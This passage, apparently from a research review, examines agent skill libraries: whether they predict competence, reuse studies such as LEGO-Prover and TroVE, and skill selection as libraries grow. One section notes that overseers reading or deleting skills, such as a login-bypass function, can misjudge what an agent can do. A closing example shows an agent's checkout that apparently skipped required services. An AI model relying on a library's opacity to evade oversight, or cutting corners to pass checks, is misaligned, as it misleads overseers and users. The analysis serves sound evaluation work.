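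Other parts of the robot agent mattered far more. The score fell to 9.13 when the agent had no information about the position and angle of its cameras. When the same model controlled the arms through different software, RoboProbe, it completed 0.8% of tasks instead of 25.0%. A description of the agent's cameras and tools would be more useful for predicting what it can do than its list of skills.

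These experiments show whether a library is worth switching on, but they can't identify which tasks depend on it unless the researchers repeat each task many times. Zhang gives the example of an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, with or without the library. If researchers run each task once with the library and once without it, the agent will succeed on a quarter of the tasks only with the library and on another quarter only without it, purely by chance.

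A large effect from removing the library also would not show that the library is a model of competence. A cook makes a much worse dinner without knives, even though the knives are not a record of what the cook can make.

### A better model under the same library

The second thought experiment replaces the base model with a much more capable one and leaves the library unchanged. The inventory is now a worse predictor of what the agent can do, because the new model succeeds at many tasks for which the library has no skill.

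Yuan and colleagues ran several generations of models with the same robot software. Qwen3.7 Plus completed none of the tasks, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 25.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 46.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because the software lets each model write its own skills, and Qwen3.7 Plus had only one attempt per task instead of six. But the 25-point gap between the two Qwen models is far larger than the one point that the skill library added.

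Upgrading the model can also make old skills harmful. Yu and colleagues wrote the same advice at three levels of detail and found that the best level differed from model to model, with no simple relation to the model's size. A library that suited the old model might slow down its replacement. Qwen3-8B, for example, was slowed down by skills that helped a model half its size.

The library would partly catch up after an upgrade, because the agent would succeed at new tasks and store new skills, and the four-part test doesn't require a competence model to change at once. But the agent adds entries only for tasks it happens to try, and a library like Voyager's never removes any, so it would list the same skills even if the agent moved to a weaker model. The list of failed tasks would also go out of date after an upgrade, because it would label achievable tasks as too hard until the agent tried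 them again.

### What an overseer can infer

People as well as agents may treat a library as a list of abilities. Someone responsible for an agent's safety might be tempted to read through its skills to find out what it can do, because the skills are in plain text or code and the weights are not.

The more dangerous mistake is to conclude that the agent can't do something because its library has no skill for it. In the example with 20 tasks, an overseer who made this mistake would have missed six of the agent's 14 successes. With the robot agent, the overseer would have missed nearly everything, since the agent scored almost as well without a library.

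Deleting a skill is similarly weak protection. Suppose an overseer finds a function for getting past a website's login page and removes it. SAGE's performance on individual tasks fell by less than one percentage point after it lost all its skills, so the agent may well be able to write the function again. After removing the skill, the overseer would have to test the agent on the task, preferably several times.

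The number of skills is a poor measure of competence too. Skill1's library filled up while the agent practised only six types of household task. SkillRL, which scored about eight points lower on the same tasks, had only 83 skills at the same point in training. A library may be large only because its rule for adding skills is loose.

A library still gives an overseer leads to investigate. It shows which methods the agent has found and is likely to use again, and the overseer can read a stored program line by line before the agent runs it. Some entries alone may be reason enough to act. Shi and colleagues warn that an unconstrained library could come to contain harmful sequences of actions, and they recommend human oversight for agents that collect skills on their own.

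### The notebook as part of the mind

These objections may be wrong about where self-knowledge would be found. Neither the library nor the base model has it alone, but the two together might. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, defend this kind of view with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and does the same. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

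Clark and Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside. One objection is that Otto, their example of a man who relies on a notebook as his memory, can lose the notebook. They answer that it only has to be reliably available when he needs it, and that people also lose some of their mental capacities when asleep or drunk. Critics object that the principle assumes what it is meant to prove, since someone who thinks minds stay inside heads would start from a different principle.

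Several recent works apply the idea to language agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a capacity missing from a bare model can appear once software is added around it. In its example, models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi played reasonably once steps for reasoning and checking were added. *The Library Theorem* (2026) counts a model with an indexed store as a different cognitive system only if the model consults the store. A model that relies only on its training is no more extended than Otto would be if he never opened his notebook. According to *Memory in the Loop* (2026), such claims depend on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play. Readers who reject functionalism can still accept the engineering results.

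If the critics are wrong and the library is part of the agent's mind, then the agent knows whatever is in its library, but that knowledge need not be about the agent itself. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote the museum's address in his notebook as 51st Street by mistake. He has a different belief from Otto and walks to the wrong street, but his belief is about the museum, not about himself. If Otto's notebook also contained a recipe for omelettes, he might know how to make one even with the notebook closed, but he still wouldn't know whether his omelettes usually turn out well. To know that, he would need a note about his own results, such as "My omelettes are fine, but I often burn the toast."

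If a skill library counts as part of an agent's mind, then the agent has the knowledge stored in it, but that knowledge is still about how to do tasks. The extended-mind argument answers the objection that a file can't be self-knowledge simply because it is a file, but not the objection that the file contains recipes rather than information about the agent.

The reply is stronger when applied to Voyager as a whole, because Voyager also includes the curriculum's lists, which are about the agent. But GPT-4 never sees the lists and the programs together, whereas Otto can open his notebook whenever he needs it.

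### Three libraries under the four-part test

Self-modelling may come in degrees, so a library may be a partial model of competence. Liu and van der Schaar arrange agents along a spectrum from extrinsic to intrinsic metacognition. The four-part test also allows degrees, since an agent can predict some of its failures or adjust its record slowly.

This view needs a lower limit, because if every trace of past success counted, a cook's stained apron would be a competence model to some small degree. A reasonable minimum is that the record should improve predictions compared with guessing from the agent's overall success rate. In the example with 20 tasks, the inventory meets this minimum only when combined with two success rates from elsewhere, and then only barely (0.20 against 0.21).

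The table applies the test to a library that contains only skills, one with lists of completed and failed tasks, and one with an estimated success rate for each skill.

| Condition | Skills only | With task records | With success estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns this agent | Only through its history | Yes | Yes, if the estimates come from its own attempts |
| Predicts failures | No | For tasks it has tried | For tasks that match a skill |
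| Changes with ability | Only by adding entries | When the agent tries a task again | Yes, if recent results count for more |
| Affects what the agent takes on | Rarely | In Voyager, yes | Only if the agent uses them for this |

The library with only skills does badly on every condition, so the three-premise argument fails for it. Task records are a large improvement for very little effort, since they are just two lists of names. Their main weakness is that they don't generalise. An agent can't work out how likely it is to find diamonds from seeing "mine gold" in its list of failures.

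Success estimates can do better, but the details matter. Skill1 updates the score of a skill after each episode with

$$U(s) \leftarrow 0.95\,U(s) + 0.05\,r,$$

where $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Recent episodes count for more than old ones, which helps when the agent changes. Suppose that a skill worked half the time in its first 100 trials, and that a better base model then raises its success rate to 90%. After 14 more trials, this score will have risen to about 0.70 on average. The formula that counts all successes equally would give only about 0.55.

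Skill1's scores are flawed estimates of competence, though. Before each task the agent retrieves five skills and uses one, but Skill1 updates the scores of all five, treating joint retrieval as a sign that the skills suit the same kind of task. A skill can therefore earn a high score from successes in which it played no part. The scores also train the agent's choice between skills but don't affect whether it accepts a task. MAGELLAN's estimates do affect which goals its agent takes on, but that agent has no skill library. SkillCommit tests where a skill works but doesn't record how often. None of these systems fills the whole right-hand column.

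Even a perfect estimate for every skill would leave out the tasks that match no skill, which were ten of the twenty tasks in the example. The agent succeeded at six of those ten. To know that, it would need a record of its results by type of task, including the tasks for which it never needed to write a skill.

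## Reuse and transfer to new tasks

In the example with 20 tasks, the agent succeeded at six that matched no skill in its library. Its base model may have been able to do them unaided, or the agent may have adapted skills stored for other tasks. If it adapted stored skills, the library would cover more tasks than its entries suggest, and anyone using it to judge the agent's competence would need to know how many more.

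### Three ways to use an old skill

An agent can benefit from a stored skill in three ways:

- Repetition: the agent does a task it has solved before, with different details. The Minecraft agent makes another wooden pickaxe in a new forest.
- Recombination: the skill becomes one part of a task the agent hasn't solved before. To make its first iron pickaxe, the agent calls its stone pickaxe program and uses the result to mine iron ore.
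- Transfer to a new kind of task: the agent does better at something for which no stored procedure was written. The lesson "check the inventory before crafting anything" might help it in a simulated kitchen, where none of its pickaxe programs would run.

Repetition is the easiest to achieve and the least informative about what else the agent can do. Most of the experiments described so far tested repetition or recombination. Voyager's trial in a new world, for example, mainly tested recombination. ExpeL's move from HotpotQA to FEVER tested transfer to a new but fairly similar kind of task.

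### Why a higher score doesn't show reuse

Researchers usually test a library by comparing an agent that has one with an agent that doesn't. If the first agent scores higher, it is natural to conclude that it reused its skills. But it often differs in other ways too. It may call the model more often, get more chances to correct its mistakes, or have a longer prompt. Four controls help to separate these explanations:

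- Counting reuses. Researchers look through the agent's solutions for stored skills that appear in more than one of them.
- Equal compute. The agent without a library gets the same budget, for instance the same number of calls to the model.
- Placebo text. The agent receives irrelevant skills of the same length, which shows whether the content matters or only the additional text.
- Wiped memory. The same agent does the same tasks, but the researchers erase its store before each one.

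Counting reuse can miss a skill that helped only as an example, and a comparison at equal compute shows whether the library was worth the compute it used but not how it worked. It is therefore best to use several controls together. Studies of two mathematics systems show how much difference these controls can make.

### LEGO-Prover

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. Its prover works on the problems, while its evolver proves small general statements called lemmas and tries to make them more useful. The lemmas go into a library, and the system adds relevant ones to the prover's prompt.

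*LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin, et al., 2024) reports that its system raised the best result on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 45.5% to 50.0%. The system wrote more than 20,000 lemmas in the process, and the paper attributes an improvement of 4.9% to these lemmas.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched the published logs for reuse. They counted $N$ reuses for a lemma that appeared in $N+1$ solutions, because the first appearance is only a use. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the total, were in the prover's prompt when it solved a problem. One of these appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. The prover might have reworded some lemmas, so the researchers also searched for lemma names. This raised the number of reused lemmas to six, each reused once.

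They then gave each problem its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems with 50 attempts each, this version solved only one problem fewer than the normal version. The test was small, with two runs, but if sharing a library mattered a great deal, the difference should have been larger.

A lemma can also help without being copied, just as a programmer might start from an old project and change most of it. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers looked for this kind of reuse by measuring what share of a lemma's words would have to be changed or removed for the lemma to fit into a proof. For instance, if 16 of a lemma's 20 words appear in the proof in the same order, the score is 4/20, or 0.2. A low score suggests that the prover borrowed from the lemma.

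Lemmas from the prompt resembled parts of a proof more closely than other lemmas did, so the prover was evidently using them. But the difference disappeared when only lemmas that resembled parts of at least two proofs were counted, because the evolver had written lemmas that each suited one problem.

LEGO-Prover's higher score may have come from using more computation. Wang, Xin and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts as Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that has the model translate each proof directly, but they didn't count the evolver's work. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated from the price of the model calls that one LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a direct translation, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. The table shows the share of problems solved.

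| Model and problems | Direct translation | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, whole test set | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth of the test set | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the test set | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover was ahead with GPT-4o and o3-mini. At the same cost, its lead with GPT-4o shrank to 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs, and it fell behind with o3-mini. With GPT-4o mini, it was behind in both comparisons. The samples for the two more expensive models were small, and Wang, Xin and colleagues used a different model from these three. Still, the results agree with the counts. A later paper, *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026), examined three published systems, including LEGO-Prover, and found that none consistently did better than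 plain prompting after accounting for cost.

### TroVE

TroVE, which Zhiruo Wang and colleagues published in 2024, answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs. For each question, a model writes 15 programs. Five use only ordinary Python, five also define a new function for a library, and five use functions already in the library. TroVE then chooses the most common answer. On 3,201 questions from the MATH benchmark, it answered 20% correctly, compared with 12% for a model that wrote programs without a library.

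Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE and found that its final libraries contained 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only two of them. A function that checks whether a number is a perfect square was reused once, and one that checks whether a number is prime was reused twice.

They also replaced the five attempts that use the library with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects they tested. In number theory, for example, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They suspected that the real advantage came from having 15 answers to vote on.

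Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, compared TroVE with a model that had no library, giving both similar compute. With one attempt per question, this model scored 14%, close to the 12% that TroVE's developers had reported for it, so they had probably given it only one attempt. With 15 attempts and a vote among the answers, it scored 24%, while TroVE scored 22% in the new runs.

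The researchers then corrected an error in TroVE's code that had put TroVE at a disadvantage. The code held a vote within each group of five programs and then a second vote among the three winners. Suppose the right answer is 12. Two of the groups each produce 9 three times and 12 twice, and the third produces 12 five times. The winners are 9, 9 and 12, so TroVE answers 9, although 12 leads by nine votes to six overall. With a single vote, TroVE's score rose to 25%, one point above the model without a library, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With the same number of model calls, TroVE took 148 hours to run and the simpler method took 84.

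The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent, and both ran TroVE with CodeLlama, a small model from 2023. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues thank Zhiruo Wang, one of TroVE's developers, for helpful conversations, but the developers don't seem to have published a reply. Wang later led the research on Agent Workflow Memory and ASI, which both store skills for websites.

Skill libraries may be better suited to websites than to math problems. After reading the MATH questions, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the questions were too varied for reuse and that Python's standard libraries already contained most of what they had in common. Their results therefore don't rule out that language models can build reusable libraries. An agent on a shopping site has to search for products repeatedly, and no standard library contains a function for that site's search box. But many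 WebArena tasks are variants of one another, so much of the reuse there is repetition.

### More general skills as a remedy

If LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to reuse, one remedy is to make skills more general, which *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents as its main idea. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, reads the successes and failures of a 7-billion-parameter agent and writes short skills from them. Some skills, such as searching unvisited places first, apply to every task in an environment, and others apply to only one type of task. The agent first learns to use skills by imitating o3's demonstrations, then trains with reinforcement learning while o3 adds skills for tasks the agent still fails.

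SkillRL succeeded on 89.9% of ALFWorld's household tasks and 72.7% of WebShop's shopping tasks. When raw trajectories replaced the skills, success fell to 61.7% and 50.2%. (The paper describes this loss as "up to 25%", but its figures give drops of 28.2 and 22.5 percentage points.) The raw trajectories seem to have lowered performance, because an agent trained by the same reinforcement learning method with no stored experience reached 77.6% and 66.1%. Prompt length can't be the main reason, since prompts with raw trajectories averaged about 1,450 tokens and those with skills just under 1,300.

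The comparison is good evidence that this small model made better use of o3's summaries than of raw records. It is weaker evidence that an agent can make its own experience more general, because o3 wrote the summaries. Without o3's demonstrations at the start, SkillRL reached only 65.2% on ALFWorld, which is also below the score of the agent with no stored experience. Xia and colleagues attribute the full system's entire 12.3-point lead over that agent to the skills, but that agent never saw any demonstrations.

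After training on two sets of questions that require a search engine, the agent also answered questions from five other sets. On one of these, Bamboogle, it scored 73.8%, compared with 54.4% for EvolveR, another agent that learns from experience. On TriviaQA and 2Wiki, the two scored about the same or EvolveR scored slightly higher. The new tasks weren't very different from the training tasks, since all the sets involve looking up facts. The training had also changed the agent's weights as well as its library.

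*SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes skills more general by merging them. The system writes one skill for each trajectory, then compares the skills' names, descriptions and contents, and combines any two whose average similarity is above 0.8. For instance, two skills for exchanging different products in an online shop might become one for exchanges in general. A third operation, improvement, instead adapts a skill to a particular task.

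For libraries built in advance, merging helped most. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, the score was 73.8 with newly written skills, 75.6 when the system also improved them and 77.5 when it merged them instead. Doing both gave 76.9. On programming problems, merging added only half a point, and improvement lowered the score by 1.2 points. Improvement may have tailored skills to particular tasks, making them less useful for others.

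However, merged skills weren't always better than no skills. In the main experiments, libraries built in advance lowered the programming score from 56.6 to 54.7 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 79.7 to 78.0 with a 27-billion-parameter model. The customer service score rose by 1.5 points with the smaller model and fell slightly with the larger one.

SkillComposer did best when it wrote a skill for the task at hand and improved it over several attempts. This is closer to Reflexion's retries than to reuse, so the right comparison is with plain retries. SkillComposer with the smaller model solved 73.7% of the programming problems after five rounds, while five independent attempts solved 69.7%. The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because SkillComposer also has to write and revise the skill in each round.

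One finding does suggest transfer to a new kind of task. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained the skill-writing model only on customer service tasks, and its skills then raised the programming score from 81.4 to 82.9. Training on programming tasks raised it to 84.0. The model carried over its ability to write skills, which is in its weights, rather than any customer service skill it had written.

### Raw records and strong models

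The opposite view is that a strong model doesn't need distilled skills, because it can search the raw logs and find what matters. Summaries also lose details, as the experiment with thirty rewrites showed. SkillRL's result is weak evidence against this view, since its agent was small and had the trajectories in its prompt instead of searching them. With GPT-4, Agent Workflow Memory did equally well on WebArena with whole trajectories and with generalised workflows.

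Newer evidence comes from *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark by researchers at Unify. The company builds agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in how well other firms' agents seem to learn, and the researchers disclose that the three agent systems they criticise all come from elsewhere. In their tests, an agent that simply kept the examples it had seen usually did better than agents that wrote their own notes, but an agent that turned the examples into tested programs did better still. Raw records can therefore be more useful than poor summaries but less useful than good ones. Whether an agent should keep records or summaries probably depends on whether it can check its summaries.

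### Skills and placebo text

A skill can be general and correct and still add nothing if the model already knows what it contains. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *SkillCenter*. The SkillCenter collection has 216,938 skills, about half from scientific papers and technical sources and the rest from public repositories and a community marketplace. The researchers gave four models small tasks in areas such as databases, parsing and graphs, and a program checked the answers. Each model tried the tasks without skills, with three skills retrieved by keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length as a placebo.

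They also invented 260 tasks with arbitrary rules, such as a made-up checksum, that nobody could guess from the task description. Each model attempted 43 to 210 of these tasks. The last column of the table shows the results when the model received the skill that explained the rule.

| Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Irrelevant skills | Invented rules, with the right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
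| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% |

On the ordinary tasks, retrieved skills never helped and did no better than irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly worse with retrieved skills, but its performance dropped almost as much with irrelevant ones, so the main problem was probably the additional text rather than bad advice. The models could already do most of these tasks without skills, so there was little room for improvement.

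On the tasks with invented rules, every model scored 0% without skills, with irrelevant skills and with retrieved skills. Retrieval didn't help because the rules weren't in SkillCenter. The success with the right skill is partly a result of the design, since the tasks were impossible without it, but it shows that models can read an unfamiliar procedure and apply it. Haiku scored 72% with the right skill, so having the right instructions doesn't guarantee success.

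Sha and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 questions about details in real SkillCenter skills, such as the dose of a chemical in a particular study. Given the right skill, the models answered between 61% and 78% correctly. With the keyword search they again scored 0%, even though the collection now contained the skills, because the search covered only titles. In all these tests the models answered in one go instead of working step by step as agents. SkillsBench, which does test agents, shows a similar pattern, with expert skills helping most in fields that the models' training had probably covered least.

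### Puzzles that return

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates repetition from transfer more cleanly than any of these studies. It uses the puzzles of the ARC benchmark, in which the solver has to work out a rule, such as filling every enclosed area, that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The puzzles require very little background knowledge. A generator can produce any number of new grids for the same rule, so an agent can encounter a rule again without being able to copy its old answer.

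The agent works through 200 grids based on 25 rules, each of which comes up eight times with gaps in between. For each grid it can request up to eight solved examples and submit up to eight wrong answers. Each example and each wrong answer adds one penalty point, and an agent that fails a grid gets the full 16. Afterwards the researchers freeze the agent and give it two tests, one with 100 new grids for the old rules and one with 100 puzzles whose rules it has not seen.

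They run each agent a second time and wipe its memory before every grid. If $U_0$ is the average cost with the wiped memory and $U$ the average cost with the memory intact, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

An agent that uses 8 points per grid with its memory wiped and 2 with its memory intact has saved 75%. Since everything else is the same, the saving must come from what the agent kept. The table shows the savings for Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

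| What the agent keeps | Qwen, old rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, old rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solved examples it paid for | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

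Stored examples and programs greatly reduced the resources agents needed for old rules. No store produced a measurable reduction for new rules, since even GLM's 7% was within the range of chance. According to Lenton and colleagues, the new rules share basic operations with the old ones. An agent could in principle have stored and recombined those operations, but none did so to any useful extent.

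The agents' own notes did poorly because they often didn't reach the model when needed or were too general. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the software around it showed only six notes at a time and chose them before it received the next puzzle, so GLM saw the right note only 40 out of 154 times. Another agent system, running GPT-6 Luna, loaded its skills every time, but they contained only general advice. When the researchers told GPT-6 Luna to write, test and store a program for each rule, it saved between 62% and 72% on the old rules across three agent systems. The results without this guidance may be slightly unfair to one of the three systems, since some of its built-in skills failed to load.

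Changing the weights was the only method that helped with new rules. Qwen played the puzzles, GLM supplied the reply it would have given in each situation, and the researchers trained Qwen to imitate those replies. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the software. Before training, Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles as an agent, but 31 when it answered in a conversation without tools. After training it solved between 47 and 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well.

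Qwen learned from a stronger model, GLM, and not only from its own attempts, so this doesn't show that weights are always a better place for experience than notes. But the researchers also had GLM write notes for Qwen. With expert guidance for both models, these notes saved Qwen 34% on the old rules and nothing measurable on the new ones, so GLM helped Qwen with unfamiliar puzzles only through Qwen's weights. The result is for a small model on the easiest version of ARC, and stronger models might make better use of notes.

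### Cheaper work and new abilities

In most of these experiments, the library either had no effect or reduced the effort needed for familiar tasks. A library saves effort overall only if the agent uses its skills often enough to make up for the work of creating them. If writing and testing a skill takes 30 model calls and each use saves four, the agent must use the skill eight times before it saves more calls than it took to create. None of LEGO-Prover's lemmas appeared in more than two solutions, so each had little chance to save effort more than once.

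A library extends what an agent can do when it contains something the agent needs and couldn't have worked out during the task. Sha and colleagues add that the agent must find the right skill, and Haiku's results suggest that it must also be able to carry the skill out. Such knowledge typically includes the habits of a particular database, the unwritten rules of an office, or a tool error that took someone a day to discover, with an invented checksum as an extreme case. Feedback can also supply this kind of knowledge, as it did for GPT-5.5 on SpreadsheetBench.

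Whether a stored program saves time or makes success possible depends on the agent's step budget. If a task takes an agent 60 steps on its own and 40 with the program, the program only saves time when the limit is 100 steps, but the agent needs it to succeed when the limit is 50. A developer can check whether the agent already had the ability by seeing if it eventually succeeds without the library, given many attempts and a generous budget.

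The skills that pass this test as real additions are the most informative about what an agent can do, because the agent would probably fail without them. But they provide little information about unfamiliar tasks. Qwen more than doubled the number of new puzzles it could solve without a new entry in any library.

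## Choosing the right skill from a growing library

A stored skill helps only if the agent finds it, recognises that it applies and carries it out. In Continual-ARC, GLM usually didn't see the note it needed, although it had only 25 rules to keep track of. A larger library covers more tasks but also gives the agent more chances to miss the right skill or pick a wrong one.

### From a task to a skill in use

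Suppose that the Minecraft agent's library has grown to 300 skills, and a player asks for iron ingots. To use its library well, the agent has to do six things:

1. Judge that it needs a skill. It may start digging without consulting the library at all.
2. Search. A search for "iron ingots" may miss a skill described as "melt ore in a furnace".
3. Choose among similar entries, such as one skill for ore near the surface and another for ore deep underground.
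4. Load the skill. With SKILL.md files the agent sees only a short description before this point, and some search software loads only an excerpt.
5. Follow the instructions, including any final check.
6. Notice if the skill doesn't fit, for instance because it assumes a furnace and the agent has none.

A failure at any of these steps can end the same way, without ingots, so a success rate alone doesn't show what went wrong.

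### Right skills among wrong ones

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' choice of skills separately from the result. The agents attempted 50 tasks under three conditions: without skills, with only the right skills, and with the right skills plus five others. Three of the five were distractors, which look relevant to the task but aren't, and two were unrelated. The researchers picked tasks that agents rarely solved without skills and solved much more often with them.

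A skill counts as selected once the agent opens its document. If $\hat{S}$ is the set of skills the agent opened and $G$ the set the task requires, the selection score is

$$\frac{2\,|\hat{S} \cap G|}{|\hat{S}| + |G|}.$$

An agent that needs three skills and opens two of them plus one distractor scores $4/6 \approx 0.67$. A separate score measures whether the agent carried out the key steps, and an agent that only claims to have done them gets no credit. The table shows averages in percent.

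| Model | Success, no skills | Success, right skills only | Success, five others added | Selection, right skills only | Selection, five others added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 88 | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 80 | 76 | 100 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 72 | 70 | 98 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 66 | 54 | 92 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 | 32 | 26 | 88 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 18 | 14 | 92 | 44 |
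| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 44 |

The five extra skills lowered the success rate of six models, although the right skills were still available. The losses are small, since each task is worth two points. A larger drop in selection also didn't always come with a larger drop in success. Gemini's selection score fell by 20 points but its success rate by only 2, or one task, while Kimi lost 6 points on selection and 12 on success. Kimi also got worse at carrying out the key steps, with its score falling from 84.2 to 72.7.

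Choosing perfectly wasn't enough either. With only the right skills, GPT-5.5 opened the correct documents every time and still failed one task in five.

Agents can learn to use skills better, but training on success alone may not teach them to. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on successful trajectories, its success rate with the five extra skills rose from 14% to 18%. When they used only successful trajectories that also showed good skill use, the rate reached 32%. An agent can open the wrong skill and still succeed by trial and error, so a successful trajectory can be a poor example of skill use.

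### Larger libraries and similar skills

In small libraries, agents seem to fail mainly because they don't look for a skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, with one right skill and the rest chosen at random. Most models reliably used the right skill when it was the only one. Performance dropped at ten skills, especially for weaker models, and then changed little. In most failed runs with the larger libraries, the agent called no skill.

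The opposite mistake, calling a useless skill, may be easier to train away. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained a model to decide when a skill would help, then added 50 irrelevant skills to its list of 18. The model never called any of the irrelevant ones, but its success rate fell from 24.2% to 21.4%, perhaps because the longer list took up more of its context.

Choosing the right skill gets harder as a library grows. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measured how often a model picked the best skill after reading all the descriptions. According to Li's survey of skill libraries, accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy delayed the decline. The survey lists other factors that affect where accuracy drops, including the quality of the search, the length of the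 descriptions and how distinct the skills are.

Zhu and colleagues added far more skills, up to 50,000 real skill documents. The models could list, search and read these, and had only to name the right skills, without doing the task. Selection scores had fallen by at least 0.10 after about 26 additions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 194 for Opus 4.7. With 50,000 additions, GPT-5.5 failed to name any of the right skills on 60% of requests, and Opus 4.7 on 40%. The rates reported for the largest libraries are all multiples of 10%, so they may come from as few as ten requests.

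How similar the skills are matters at least as much as how many there are. With 50 skills added, GPT-5.5's selection score was 0.84 if they were unrelated to the task and 0.59 if they closely resembled the right skill. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found the same pattern with embedding-based search, which ranked a right skill first 84.1% of the time in a pool of 100 with random others, but only 70.5% of the time in a pool of five with similar ones. An agent that practises related tasks and stores a skill after each success will tend to fill its library with near-duplicates.

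### Receiving a skill and having to find it

Jiang and colleagues also had agents do SkillsBench tasks with the whole pool available and recorded which skills they opened. As the pool grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that were right fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%.

The 3.3% sounds worse than it is because it counts every skill an agent looked at. An agent that opened all 100 documents to find the single right one would score 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.7%, so it apparently often browsed much of the pool. In pools of 100, the agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the right skills.

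The success rate may have held steady as the pool grew because the agent gained little from the skills at any pool size. Jiang and colleagues conclude that opening the exact right skill is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a related one can also help, but their experiment didn't include runs without skills. In the SkillsBench study, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same software passed 36.0% of tasks without skills and 60.8% with expert ones. In Jiang and colleagues' pools it passed 36% to 39%, though the setups differ.

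*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure this gap directly. Each agent attempts the same tasks without skills, with skills a person has selected for the task, and with an installed library it has to search itself. If the scores were, for example, 40%, 60% and 48%, the selected skills would add 20 points, and the agent would lose 12 of those points when it had to find the skills itself. The November 2026 version describes the design but has no results yet.

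The design also separates the effects of the model, the surrounding software and memory, which most studies mix together. The software determines which folders the agent can search and how it sees the descriptions. Researchers usually test each model with its maker's own software, so a difference between two agents could come from either the model or the software. Dong and colleagues therefore plan to run all 11 of their models with all four software systems. They also plan to run every combination with memory off and with it on, because notes from an earlier attempt can contain the same procedure as a skill and hide the skill's effect. With three repeats, this comes to 3,168 runs, but they cover only four tasks, from materials science and biology, so even a precise result would reveal little about other kinds of work.

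### Following a skill too loosely or too rigidly

In another part of their study, Jiang and colleagues compared 528 sets of three runs, with all three runs in a set on the same task. Agents succeeded 59.1% of the time with no stored experience, 55.9% with cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and 61.9% with a skill that a model had written from those records. The skills' lead over the records was probably real, but their lead over no experience could have been due to chance.

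A language model then labelled what had mattered most in each run. With skills, failures in setting up the software environment almost disappeared (0.2% of runs, against 5.3% without stored experience), while wrong algorithms were nearly as common as before (7.4% against 8.3%). In 10.0% of runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored it, but one label covers both, so the figure doesn't show which is more common. Some agents followed the instructions mechanically, missed a condition, or kept an assumption that no longer held. The labels also contain errors, since the model classified 10.4% of the runs without stored experience as successes guided by a skill.

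A single line of a skill can make a large difference. In one example, the agent had to speed up a slow online shop. The checkout had to take less than 800 milliseconds and had to request the user's identity, the shop's settings and the user's profile from outside services. The profile request needed the user's identity first, but not the settings.

- The agent without stored experience produced a checkout that took 7 milliseconds. It failed because a checkout this fast had probably skipped the outside services.
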